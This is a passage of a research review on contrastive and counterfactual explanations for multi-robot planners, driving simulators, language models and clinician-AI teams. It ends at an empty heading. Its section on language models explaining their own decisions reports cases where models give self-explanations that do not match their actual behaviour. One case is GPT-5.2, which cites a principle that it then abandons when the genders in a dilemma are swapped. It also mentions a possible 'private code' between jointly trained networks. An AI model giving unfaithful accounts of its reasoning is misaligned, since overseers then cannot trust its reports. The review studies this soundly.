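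## A human operator who questions a robot team's assignments

A person who supervises several robots often has to approve their plan before they set off. Boggess and colleagues could only tell such a person what a trained team had done in sample runs. If a planning program assigns the tasks instead, it can work out the person's own plan and compare it with the one it made. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this, *CE-MRS* (Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Robot Systems).

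In Schneider and colleagues' example, an operator is in charge of an ambulance, two fire engines and a dump truck, which have to clear debris, set up a camp, rescue people and defuse a bomb. The operator might ask why the dump truck is not clearing a particular pile. Schneider and colleagues assume only that the plan is the best one for the description the planner received, and a colleague may have made mistakes when entering it. The explanation should therefore either justify the plan or help the operator find a mistake in the description. The planner is a search program with no neural network, but an operator could question a neural planner in the same way if it accepted assignments fixed in advance.

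### From a question to a second plan

The planner starts from a description of the problem,

D = (Q, φ, T, Y*).

Q lists each robot's traits, such as how much it can carry and whether it has a forklift, and φ lists the robots' speeds. T is a network of tasks, with an arrow wherever the robots must finish one task before starting another. Y* lists the traits that each task requires. From D, the planner computes a solution,

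S = (A, σ, M),

where A is a table with a 1 for each robot and task that go together and a 0 elsewhere, σ is the schedule and M is the set of routes.

The operator asks one or more questions of the form "Why is this robot not assigned to that task?" Together, the questions define a different table, A′. The planner's scheduler turns A′ into a schedule σ′, and its route planner turns σ′ into routes M′, completing the operator's solution, S′. S′ is infeasible if a robot lacks a trait that its new task requires, if the tasks come in a forbidden order or if no route exists. In that case, the explanation gives information about the cause. Otherwise, the program compares S′ with S.

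The scheduler uses the operator's table as it is and does not reassign the other robots to improve the plan. Even if S′ takes longer than S, there may still be a faster plan in which the dump truck clears that pile.

### What the operator reads

With four robots and seven tasks, the program compares 12 values: the total time, the time for each task and the time for each robot. It reports every changed assignment, but reports a time only if it differs by more than 10%. Schneider and colleagues chose this threshold by simulating many questions.

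The program then fills in sentence templates. In one example, the operator proposes giving the dump truck a job that the planner assigned to the ambulance. The explanation lists both robots' traits next to the traits the job requires. It also states that the operator's solution would take 32% more time, 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and that the job itself would take 154% more. It gives the robots' speeds as a possible reason, 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the dump truck. The ambulance's speed should make an operator suspicious, because 40 metres per second is 144 km/h, which is implausibly fast for clearing debris. The true speed is 8 metres per second, and the wrong value is one of the errors that Schneider and colleagues planted.

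The percentages are misleading as worded. An increase from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is 39%, but the reported 32% is roughly the difference divided by the average of the two times. If the program calculated the other figure the same way, "154% more" means almost eight times as long. An operator who takes the wording literally will underestimate large differences, because this measure cannot exceed 200%.

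An explanation can also be wrong about the robots because the recorded description of them is inaccurate, even if it follows correctly from that description. Suppose the ambulance is 9.6 km from a pile of debris and the dump truck is 3.6 km away. At the recorded speeds, the ambulance arrives in four minutes and the dump truck in 15, so the planner sends the ambulance. At its true speed, the ambulance needs 20 minutes. The dump truck would be slower only if the ambulance travels faster than about 10.7 metres per second. This limit is a kind of robustness radius for the explanation, and an operator who knew it could check it against experience. CE-MRS shows the speeds but does not compute the limit.

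### Two other ways to build the alternative

Georgara, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Sierra (2022), in *Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team Formation*, explain an assignment by forbidding it and rerunning the whole planner. In their example, a professor uses a planner to divide 20 students into five project teams according to their skills, personalities and preferences, and then asks why student 15 is on the team that will explore simulated planets. When the explainer forbids that assignment and reruns the planner, student 15 moves to a project about energy markets and four other students change teams.

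The professor can choose from 13 question templates. The explainer turns a question about why something happened into a rule forbidding it, and a question about why something did not happen into a rule requiring it. It then gives any team that breaks the rule a score of zero. An allocation's quality is the product of its team scores, so a single zero rules out the whole allocation. The explainer can therefore use an existing team-formation program without modifying it. Some questions take several runs. For example, to explain why a team of four exists, the explainer has to separate each of its six pairs in turn.

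The answer comes at three levels. Student 15 would be less skilled for the energy project, two of the five projects would get less skilled teams, and the allocation as a whole would be 36% less suitable. Georgara and colleagues tested the explainer on 20 artificial problems. They measured readability with a formula based on sentence length and the share of complex words, but did not ask any users. For questions about why a team includes one person instead of another, the individual level gave a reason against the alternative for only about 17% of the people concerned. A truthful answer to such a question may be that the plan is better for the group but not for the person asking.

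Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, also enforce what the user wants, but they try to keep the rest of the plan as it was. Their program, CMAoE, looks for a new solution S′ that has the requested property and maximises

α · quality(S′) − β · changes(S, S′),

where α and β are weights. In their example, Alice asks why a shared store has no room for her bed. Including it would push out Bob's bed, which is worth 4 to him, while hers is worth 2 to her. The short explanation is that her request would cost the group 2 units of value, and the full one also lists the two changes.

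A large β keeps the explanation short but can exaggerate the cost of the request. Suppose the program could also make room for Alice's bed by rearranging several smaller items, at a cost of 1. With a large β, it would still swap the beds and report a cost of 2, whereas with a large α it would find the lower-cost arrangement and give a longer explanation. Zehtabi and colleagues used a large α in their user studies.

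### Whether operators found the mistakes

Schneider and colleagues tested their explanations on 22 people at an American university. Their breakdown of participants by gender adds up to 27, so at least one figure is wrong. Eleven participants received explanations from CE-MRS, and the other 11 received tables from CMAoE. After a tutorial and two practice rounds, each person worked through six scenarios in random order. The description was correct in two scenarios and contained five errors in each of the other four.

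Participants first judged whether the plan looked right. If they suspected a mistake, they could propose other assignments, read the explanations and correct the description, until they thought it was right or gave up.

| Measure | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the plan before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors that participants corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
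| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Scenarios that ended with an error remaining | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgements of the description at the end | 18.2% | 22.7% |

Each person faced 20 errors. The CE-MRS group corrected between 12 and 13 of them on average, and the other group corrected about six. The CE-MRS group did better on errors in the robots' traits and the tasks' requirements. The groups did not differ significantly on speeds, but each person encountered only two wrong speeds, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

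The comparison favours CE-MRS, because Zehtabi and colleagues designed CMAoE to justify a plan, not to find faults in the data behind it. When an operator's proposal was infeasible, CMAoE reported only that it could not run, whereas CE-MRS printed the relevant traits. The study shows that people find more mistakes when an explanation shows them the relevant data. Every group received a contrastive explanation, so the study does not show that people need a contrast to find those mistakes.

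The participants' judgements were poor both before and after the explanations. Four of the six scenarios contained errors, so someone who called every plan faulty would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as the participants. At the end, both groups did much worse than a coin toss. In most cases they accepted a description that still contained errors. This final judgement was harder, since a single remaining error was enough to make it wrong, but it is the one an operator makes before sending the robots out. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of explanation helped with it and that it will require other techniques.

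### Fewer complaints and more trust

Zehtabi and colleagues showed each of 207 computer science students two or three plans, from different problems, that were deliberately unfavourable to the student. Each plan came with a different kind of explanation: a short one, a full one or the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". In the storage problem, average satisfaction with the plan on a five-point scale rose from 1.52 before any explanation to 2.77 after the full explanation and 1.58 after the apology. The desire to complain fell from 4.32 to 2.97 after the full explanation and 4.11 after the apology.

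A second study, with 40 people, compared the full explanation with one that told people which different preferences would have got them what they wanted. In the storage problem, the full explanation was better at reducing people's desire to complain, but the two worked equally well for a wedding seating plan.

Fewer complaints are welcome if the plan is sound. But in four of Schneider and colleagues' six scenarios, the operator should have complained, so an explanation that made people more satisfied would have done harm. Zehtabi and colleagues did not include faulty plans, so their results do not show whether the explanations also discourage justified complaints.

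*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies trust. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has adopted. Its programmers write the goals, plans and conditions as a tree, so the agent can give its reasons by reading them from the tree.

One such agent fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. Its full answer to "why?" has six parts: it wants kitchen coffee, it has its own card, a colleague's card is also available, another colleague who has a coffee machine is out, it prefers its own card to the colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. Asked why it did not take the colleague's card, it needs to say only that it has its own card and prefers to use it. The program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions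 separate, drops the goals they share and keeps the reasons for the choice made there. If the user does not name an alternative, the program includes every reason that counts against at least one alternative.

In tests on 1,000 random trees, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanations had more than ten parts, so the reduction in length was greater for longer explanations.

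Winikoff then recruited people online and analysed 104 of 161 responses, after removing those with failed attention checks or inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation.

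Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The wording of the scenarios, given in the extended version of *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, suggests why. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. It did so because the first side was ready. When the drone flew to a charging station, the contrastive explanation was that it was not there yet, with no mention of the low battery. In both cases the program had contrasted the action with an alternative that few people would have had in mind.

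Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of five for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. In one of the six scenarios, participants felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations, but a difference of that size would occur by chance in at least one of six tests about a quarter of the time.

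The robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was appropriate. The study did not test whether participants would have noticed a mistake, and they gave opinions rather than making decisions.

### Whether people decide better

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) did measure the decisions of its participants, 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. In an ordinary explanation, it lists everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive one, it acknowledges that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but says pilates does more for flexibility.

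Buçinca and colleagues chose the alternative by training a second model on earlier people's answers and using it to predict what an average person would pick. This addresses the problem with Winikoff's pancake. People who saw these explanations improved more at choosing exercises on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People who saw a randomly chosen alternative learned less than those who saw the predicted one, though this difference was only marginally significant. People who chose first and then saw their choice compared with the AI's learned about as much as those who saw the predicted alternative, but felt less competent and less in control.

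This is the best evidence that contrast helps people decide, but the experiment covered only short-term learning. The right answer came from a scoring formula that the researchers wrote with an exercise expert, so participants were partly learning the formula. A robot operator's alternatives are also harder to predict than a choice among seven exercises.

The evidence on reliance is more mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people followed a language model's wrong answers less often when it presented evidence both for and against a claim. In *The Role of User Feedback in Enhancing Understanding and Trust*, an experiment with 70 people, counterfactuals from the program UFCE led to better task performance than those from DiCE. People also relied more on the suggestions that came with UFCE's counterfactuals. More reliance is good only when the advice is right, so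 a study has to include some bad advice to show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

### What nobody has measured about robustness

The 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on robustness. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) studied how people respond to counterfactuals that resemble real data. This restriction is supposed to make counterfactuals more robust, but a counterfactual can resemble real data and still not tolerate deviations.

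The closest experiment since then is by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanation, and a second saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's estimate. A third saw a point counterfactual, which gave exact changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gave a range for each feature. Röber and colleagues generated the ranges with Maragno and colleagues' method for finding regions, using a robustness radius of 0.05, so each range covered a tenth of the feature's scale.

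People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than those who saw no explanation, and they let the AI decide more often when they could choose. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but they report no significant differences between the types of explanation. Their evidence that ranges are better than points is weak. The effect on accuracy was 0.16 for ranges and 0.12 for points on the same scale, and only the effect for ranges was statistically significant. None of the explanations helped people predict the AI's estimates for new houses, and the effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

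More importantly, the participants could not act on any advice by changing the houses, so no explanation could fail because someone followed it inexactly. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use ranges, but it did not test whether they benefit from robustness.

No published experiment seems to have tested the second question. Asking people to rate explanations would not be enough to answer it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found, with about 200 participants, that the best predictors of satisfaction were whether a change seemed feasible and whether people trusted it to work. This suggests that people care about robustness, but they cannot see it, so they would presumably give a fragile recommendation the same rating as a robust one with the same wording.

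A proper test would give people advice, let them act on it and run the model on what they did. Some would receive the closest counterfactual, some a robust one and some a robust one with its safe range. The researchers would record how far people missed the target, how often the advice failed, and whether people still followed the next advice after a failure. They would also have to count the people who never tried, because robust advice usually requires larger changes and could work for everyone who follows it yet help fewer people overall. A trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as PROBE's on the census data, from a 50% failure rate to 35%.

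Operators of a robot team would read an explanation and choose between the planner's solution and their own. The researchers would then run both with realistic delays and errors in the robots' speeds, and count how often the operators had chosen the one that finished first.

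## Interacting vehicles explained by a language model

A planning program can compute an operator's alternative plan because it controls every robot, but nobody controls all the cars on a public road. Explaining why a self-driving car changed lanes therefore requires working out how the other drivers would have behaved in other circumstances. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a program that does this by simulation. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, chooses what to change, a traffic simulator plays out the result, and the language model writes an explanation from the outcomes.

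AXIS builds on a theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking rather than the tree, because in similar situations a sober driver does not crash, while a drunk driver would probably have crashed even without that tree. AXIS likewise changes what one vehicle does and checks whether the action being explained still happens.

### From a lane change to its cause

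In one scenario, a self-driving car (vehicle 0) approaches a T-junction in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes sharply to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane while vehicle 2 waits at the junction. A user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"

AXIS first converts the scene into text, including named manoeuvres such as "change left" and "stop", which a language model handles better than long lists of accelerations. The language model can then add a vehicle, remove one, ask what would happen if a vehicle did something else, or look up what a vehicle was doing. In each round it makes one such query, receives the result and drafts an explanation. The loop ends after ten rounds or when the language model replies that it has enough information, and it then writes a final answer from the whole exchange. These are the queries in Gyevnár and colleagues' illustration:

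| Query | Result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at time 40? | It was changing lanes to the right. | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane. |
| Remove vehicle 1. | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane. | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1. |
| What if vehicle 0 follows its lane from time 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane. | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient. |
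| What was vehicle 2 doing at time 60? | It was giving way. | Vehicle 2 had no influence. |

The final answer is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down, which matches the researchers' account. Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 gave the wrong cause, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

Even here, the conclusions go slightly beyond the evidence. Removing vehicle 1 shows that its presence mattered, but not that its lane change did. To test the lane change, AXIS would have to keep vehicle 1 in the left lane, and an explanation by another model, DeepSeek-V3, cites a run that does this. Similarly, AXIS would have to remove vehicle 2 to show that it had no influence.

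### What the tests found

Gyevnár and colleagues used ten simulated scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios involve ordinary driving, two have a driver who behaves irrationally, and three have a vehicle hidden from view. A preprint of the same title (2025) lists 22 user questions about the scenarios.

Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on its correctness, judged against the researchers' account, and on its general quality. It also used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each. Without an explanation, it predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the manoeuvre 53% of the time. The table shows each model's results without and with AXIS.

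| Model | Correctness | Quality | Goal predicted | Manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

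Correctness rose for all five models, but predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three of them, and quality ratings also fell for three. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the longer explanations from the reasoning models confused the judge. The test also had only 22 questions, so an increase from 59% to 73% means three more correct predictions.

The comparison favours AXIS because Gyevnár and colleagues scored it on the round whose explanation the judge had rated best, and a user would not know which round that was. The preprint also gives averages over all rounds for each scenario. Weighted by the number of questions, the average correctness scores are about 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.2 for Llama, almost the same as without AXIS. These averages understate AXIS's performance because they include early drafts, so the fairest comparison would use the final answer.

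The judge is another weakness. In the preprint, the reference account for the first scenario has the car moving left instead of right, so the judge may have marked down correct explanations. It also gave low ratings for quality to explanations without exact times and distances, though people may not want such detail. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test the explanations on people and recommend doing so next.

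### What can go wrong on the way to an answer

AXIS's simulator may be wrong about other drivers because each simulated vehicle plans its route with a search algorithm, whereas a human driver might hesitate, misjudge a gap or brake for no visible reason. The test scenarios were also simulated, so they do not show how good the answers would be on a real road.

The language model may also choose unhelpful counterfactuals. In one of the irrational scenarios, vehicle 1 stops as if waiting to turn left, then drives straight and collides with the self-driving car, which has pulled out. A run in which vehicle 1 turned left would help to show the cause. But in the irrational scenarios, the models mostly ignored the irrational behaviour and focused on the self-driving car. When a vehicle was hidden, they either missed its influence or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden, even though the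 prompt included a warning that some might be. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A sensible question can be ambiguous. For example, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes?" might mean "Why did it change lanes rather than brake?" or "Why did it change lanes then rather than wait until after the junction?" *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined whether language models infer the same unspoken alternative as people do.

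Vague words cause a similar problem. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to answer questions about a single trained agent that controls the pumps in a system of water tanks. If a user asks what would happen if the agent were more conservative, the program smooths its actions with the formula

newₜ = newₜ₋₁ + α · (oldₜ − newₜ₋₁),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent raised a pump from 2 volts to 4 and kept it there. With α = 0.5, the next three settings are 3, 3.5 and 3.75 volts, and with α = 0.8 they are 3.6, 3.92 and 3.98. Both are more conservative than the original, but they could lead to different outcomes, and the language model has to choose one. For requests that need a new control rule, one language model writes the code and another checks whether it does what the user asked. The program matched 96.7% of questions to the right kind of analysis,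 but a correct match does not ensure a good choice of α.

Finally, the explanation can go beyond what the simulations support. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. The runs it cited support the claim that vehicle 1 was a cause, but they cannot rule out every other cause. AXIS does not check the final text against the simulation results.

### One simulated run or a whole set

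Suppose a self-driving car normally travels at 10 metres per second and changes lanes if staying behind another vehicle would delay it by more than two seconds over the 60 metres to a junction. Following a vehicle at v metres per second delays it by 60/v − 6 seconds. The vehicle ahead slows down to turn, and the car changes lanes. To test whether the slowing caused the lane change, the simulator replaces that vehicle with one that goes straight on at 9 metres per second. The delay is then only 0.7 seconds, so the car stays in its lane.

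The language model might then write, "If the vehicle ahead had not been turning, the car would have stayed in its lane." But a cautious driver going straight on at 7 metres per second would delay the car by 2.6 seconds, and the car would still change lanes. The explanation is true only if the driver ahead travels at 7.5 metres per second or more.

AXIS runs one simulation for each counterfactual, so it tests a single behaviour by the other driver. A certificate would cover a whole set of behaviours, such as every speed from 7.5 to 10 metres per second. Repeating the simulation with random variations could give a probabilistic guarantee, like the one a lender gets from sampling altered networks, if real drivers vary as the simulator assumes.

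A proof would also depend on the simulator, because it would cover only the behaviour that the simulator's rules allow. It would also be hard to obtain for vehicles that plan by search and interact continuously. Simulation is much easier to apply, and a single run can refute a wrong explanation if the car behaves differently from what the explanation predicts.

### When a language model explains its own decision

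AXIS uses a language model to explain the decisions of a separate driving program. If a language model makes the decision itself, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether the reply can be trusted. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. They ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, so they knew which changes would alter its answer.

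When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed far more than necessary. o3's counterfactuals were always valid, but it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time when explaining what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million. When asked for the smallest valid change, the models usually changed too little for the counterfactual to be valid. On the income data, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest valid change in more than 32% of cases on any data set.

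The finding held when the prompts were reworded. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested one of the models with 20 versions of each explanation request, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. They also reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of the originally invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every version.

Other studies have found that what a model reports can change even when its task does not. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), models ranked the features behind their answers differently when asked repeatedly. Giving them a fixed list of feature names made the rankings more stable, but none of four more elaborate prompting strategies consistently made them more accurate. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant a task was. Their ratings fell after they used a tool that added text to their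 context without changing the state of the task. Claude Opus 4.5's rating, for example, fell from 4.00 to 2.55. This suggests that self-reports can reflect how a situation is described, although the ratings are not counterfactuals.

Validity also varies with the task and the model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that validity was especially low on mathematics problems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) compared ten models on two language tasks and found that each doubling in model size raised validity by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing the text made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to change its answer.

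Self-explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how another model, one of 18, would answer a question after seeing its answer to a similar one. Also seeing that model's explanation raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people predict answers too, though how much depended on which similar questions the researchers chose.

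But between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne, Kang and colleagues' study led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

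The safest approach is to run the counterfactual. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the names "max" and "min" were to blame, an investigating model changed them to "a" and "b", and the error then occurred in only one of 30 attempts. A full investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured outcomes as evidence, but not the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete.

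### Putting a certificate into plain language

A proof removes doubt about untested cases, but someone still has to explain it to the user. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) explains certificates about financial compliance procedures. These certificates are structured records that show, for example, that a procedure can reach a certain state or can never leave a safe set of states.

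One neural network turns the certificate C into an English explanation, copying the names of states directly from it. A second network sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the certificate, producing C′. A conventional program then extracts the set of facts F from each certificate and computes

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)| and completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|.

Suppose the certificate describes a path from an identity check through sanctions screening to a collateral check. It contains five facts, namely three states and two steps. If the explanation leaves out the screening, the second network might reconstruct a path with two states and a direct step between them. Both states are in the original but the direct step is not, so soundness is 2/3 and completeness is 2/5. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if the reconstruction contains no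 wrong facts.

On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the explanations passed. The best pair of general-purpose language models, one writing and the other reconstructing, reached 76.1%. When the explanations followed sentence patterns absent from the networks' training data, 82.4% passed. Of the 42 failures on the main test, 20 named the right state but gave it the wrong role, such as placing it in the wrong step of a proof. Another 14 omitted states, and eight misdescribed the proof's structure.

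The specialised system's advantage over general-purpose models comes from trying many settings. With its best single setting, it reached only 61.7%. It reached 90.0% by using the best setting for some kinds of certificate and, for the others, generating explanations with 37 settings and choosing the one whose reconstruction recovered the most facts. The same reconstruction network therefore helped to select and grade the explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues did not use this selection step for the general-purpose models, citing its cost.

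Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations, because the second network sometimes makes mistakes even when the text is correct. But it could also reconstruct the right certificate from a text that would mislead a person. The two networks trained together, so they might have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers altered the explanations from the best single setting. Shuffling the words reduced the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two state names reduced it to 17.1%. The second network does depend on the words and their order, but this does not show that people would understand them in the same way. The people responsible for the procedures found the explanations comprehensible, but there was no formal study with readers.

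The check also does not show that the proof is correct. If a faulty verifier produces a false certificate, a faithful explanation will repeat the error. A correct proof can also come with a misleading explanation. Suppose a verifier proves that the self-driving car stays in its lane whenever the vehicle ahead travels at 7.5 to 10 metres per second. The sentence "the car would have stayed in its lane if the vehicle ahead had not been turning" leaves out this range, and it is false if a cautious driver ahead travels at 7 metres per second.

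Rodriguez and colleagues' system cannot reliably copy numerical counts into its explanations, so it is not ready for certificates like this one, where the numbers matter most. For a single range, a template with blanks for the two speeds would be more reliable than a neural network. The reconstruction check may be more useful for AXIS, whose explanations are too varied for templates. A second model could list the simulated outcomes that an explanation implies, and a program could compare them with the simulator's log.

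## A clinician and an AI agent who treat a patient together

A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvre, even when other drivers influence it. In a hospital, an AI agent may only propose a treatment, which a clinician then accepts or replaces. The patient's outcome depends on both, and each reacts to what the other has done, so an explanation of the outcome has to account for the clinician as well as the neural network.

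### Eight treatments and a right to override

The most detailed work on this arrangement, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), uses a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four of the patient's vital signs, and some patients also have diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician accepts the recommendation or substitutes another treatment. The pair succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

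The clinician is also a program. The researchers computed its preferred treatments from the simulator's true probabilities. They computed the AI's preferred treatments from altered probabilities that overstate the benefit of antibiotics and understate that of vasopressors, so the clinician has reason to override the AI. A single number, μ, sets how much the clinician trusts the AI, whatever the patient's condition.

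*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), the same group's next paper, examines a run in which treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. That change would have altered the patient's condition, the AI's later recommendations and the clinician's later decisions, and the 82% combines all of these effects.

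### Effects that pass through the other party

Suppose that in a single round the AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended E, the patient would have lived. This could be because the clinician would have found E so unsuitable that they replaced it with F, and F would have saved the patient. The patient's survival in that case therefore doesn't show that E was the better treatment.

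The agent-specific effect separates these possibilities by comparing three versions of events. In the first, the AI recommends E and everyone responds naturally. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI makes all the recommendations it actually made, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first version. The clinician-specific effect is

P(survival in the third version) − P(survival in the second).

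In the example, the clinician gives F in the third version and the patient lives, so the effect is 1 and the whole benefit comes through the clinician.

Path-specific effects, an older tool, compare only two versions and can give misleading results over several rounds. Suppose a clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is critical. A different recommendation could still influence this clinician by changing the patient's condition, but one natural path-specific measure is always zero for them. Another path-specific measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors.

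Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. They found 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The clinician-specific effect of the AI's alternatives fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. Even at μ = 0.6, this effect exceeded 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI's alternatives. An auditor who saw only the total effect might blame the AI's recommendation in these cases, although a different response from the clinician could have achieved most of the benefit.

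### Splitting the 82%

The 2024 paper divides the total effect with the help of an intermediate version of events. The patient still receives ventilation at step 10, but both parties later act as they would have done after vasopressors. Let S be the probability of success. Then

total effect = [S(intermediate) − S(actual)] + [S(changed) − S(intermediate)].

In the sepsis run, S is 0 for the actual events, about 0.374 for the intermediate version and 0.82 for the changed one. The part that passes through later decisions is therefore 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The other 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition.

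The researchers use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. It adds the clinician and the AI in both possible orders and averages the increase that each brings. Suppose changing only the AI's later recommendations would raise the chance of success by 0.2, changing only the clinician's later decisions would raise it by 0.1, and changing both would raise it by 0.4. The AI adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The clinician's share is 0.15. These shares add up to the joint effect of 0.4, while the separate effects add up to only 0.3. In the sepsis simulator, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions.

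Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares of the effect to assign blame. A clinician should be able to foresee how a drug will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of the AI will respond. On that assumption, the clinician in the sepsis run would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, because the other 26.5% of the effect passes through the AI.

This figure depends partly on the formula's convention of changing the later decisions before the treatment at step 10. Suppose a patient would survive only with both vasopressors at step 10 and a different follow-up at step 12. Changing the follow-up alone would not save the patient, so the formula attributes the whole effect to the patient's condition. The opposite order would attribute the whole effect to the later decisions, because changing step 10 alone would not save the patient either. The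 researchers average over the order of the two parties, but not over the order of these changes. A hospital that wanted to use such figures could compute them in both orders and report the range.

The method also divides the patient's part of the effect among the steps of the treatment, according to how much knowing the patient's state at each step would reduce uncertainty. In the sepsis run, it assigns almost all of that part to step 13. This shows when the outcome was still uncertain, which is not quite the same as when the treatment took effect. In a fully predictable simulation, the method could not make this division.

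### What the records cannot settle

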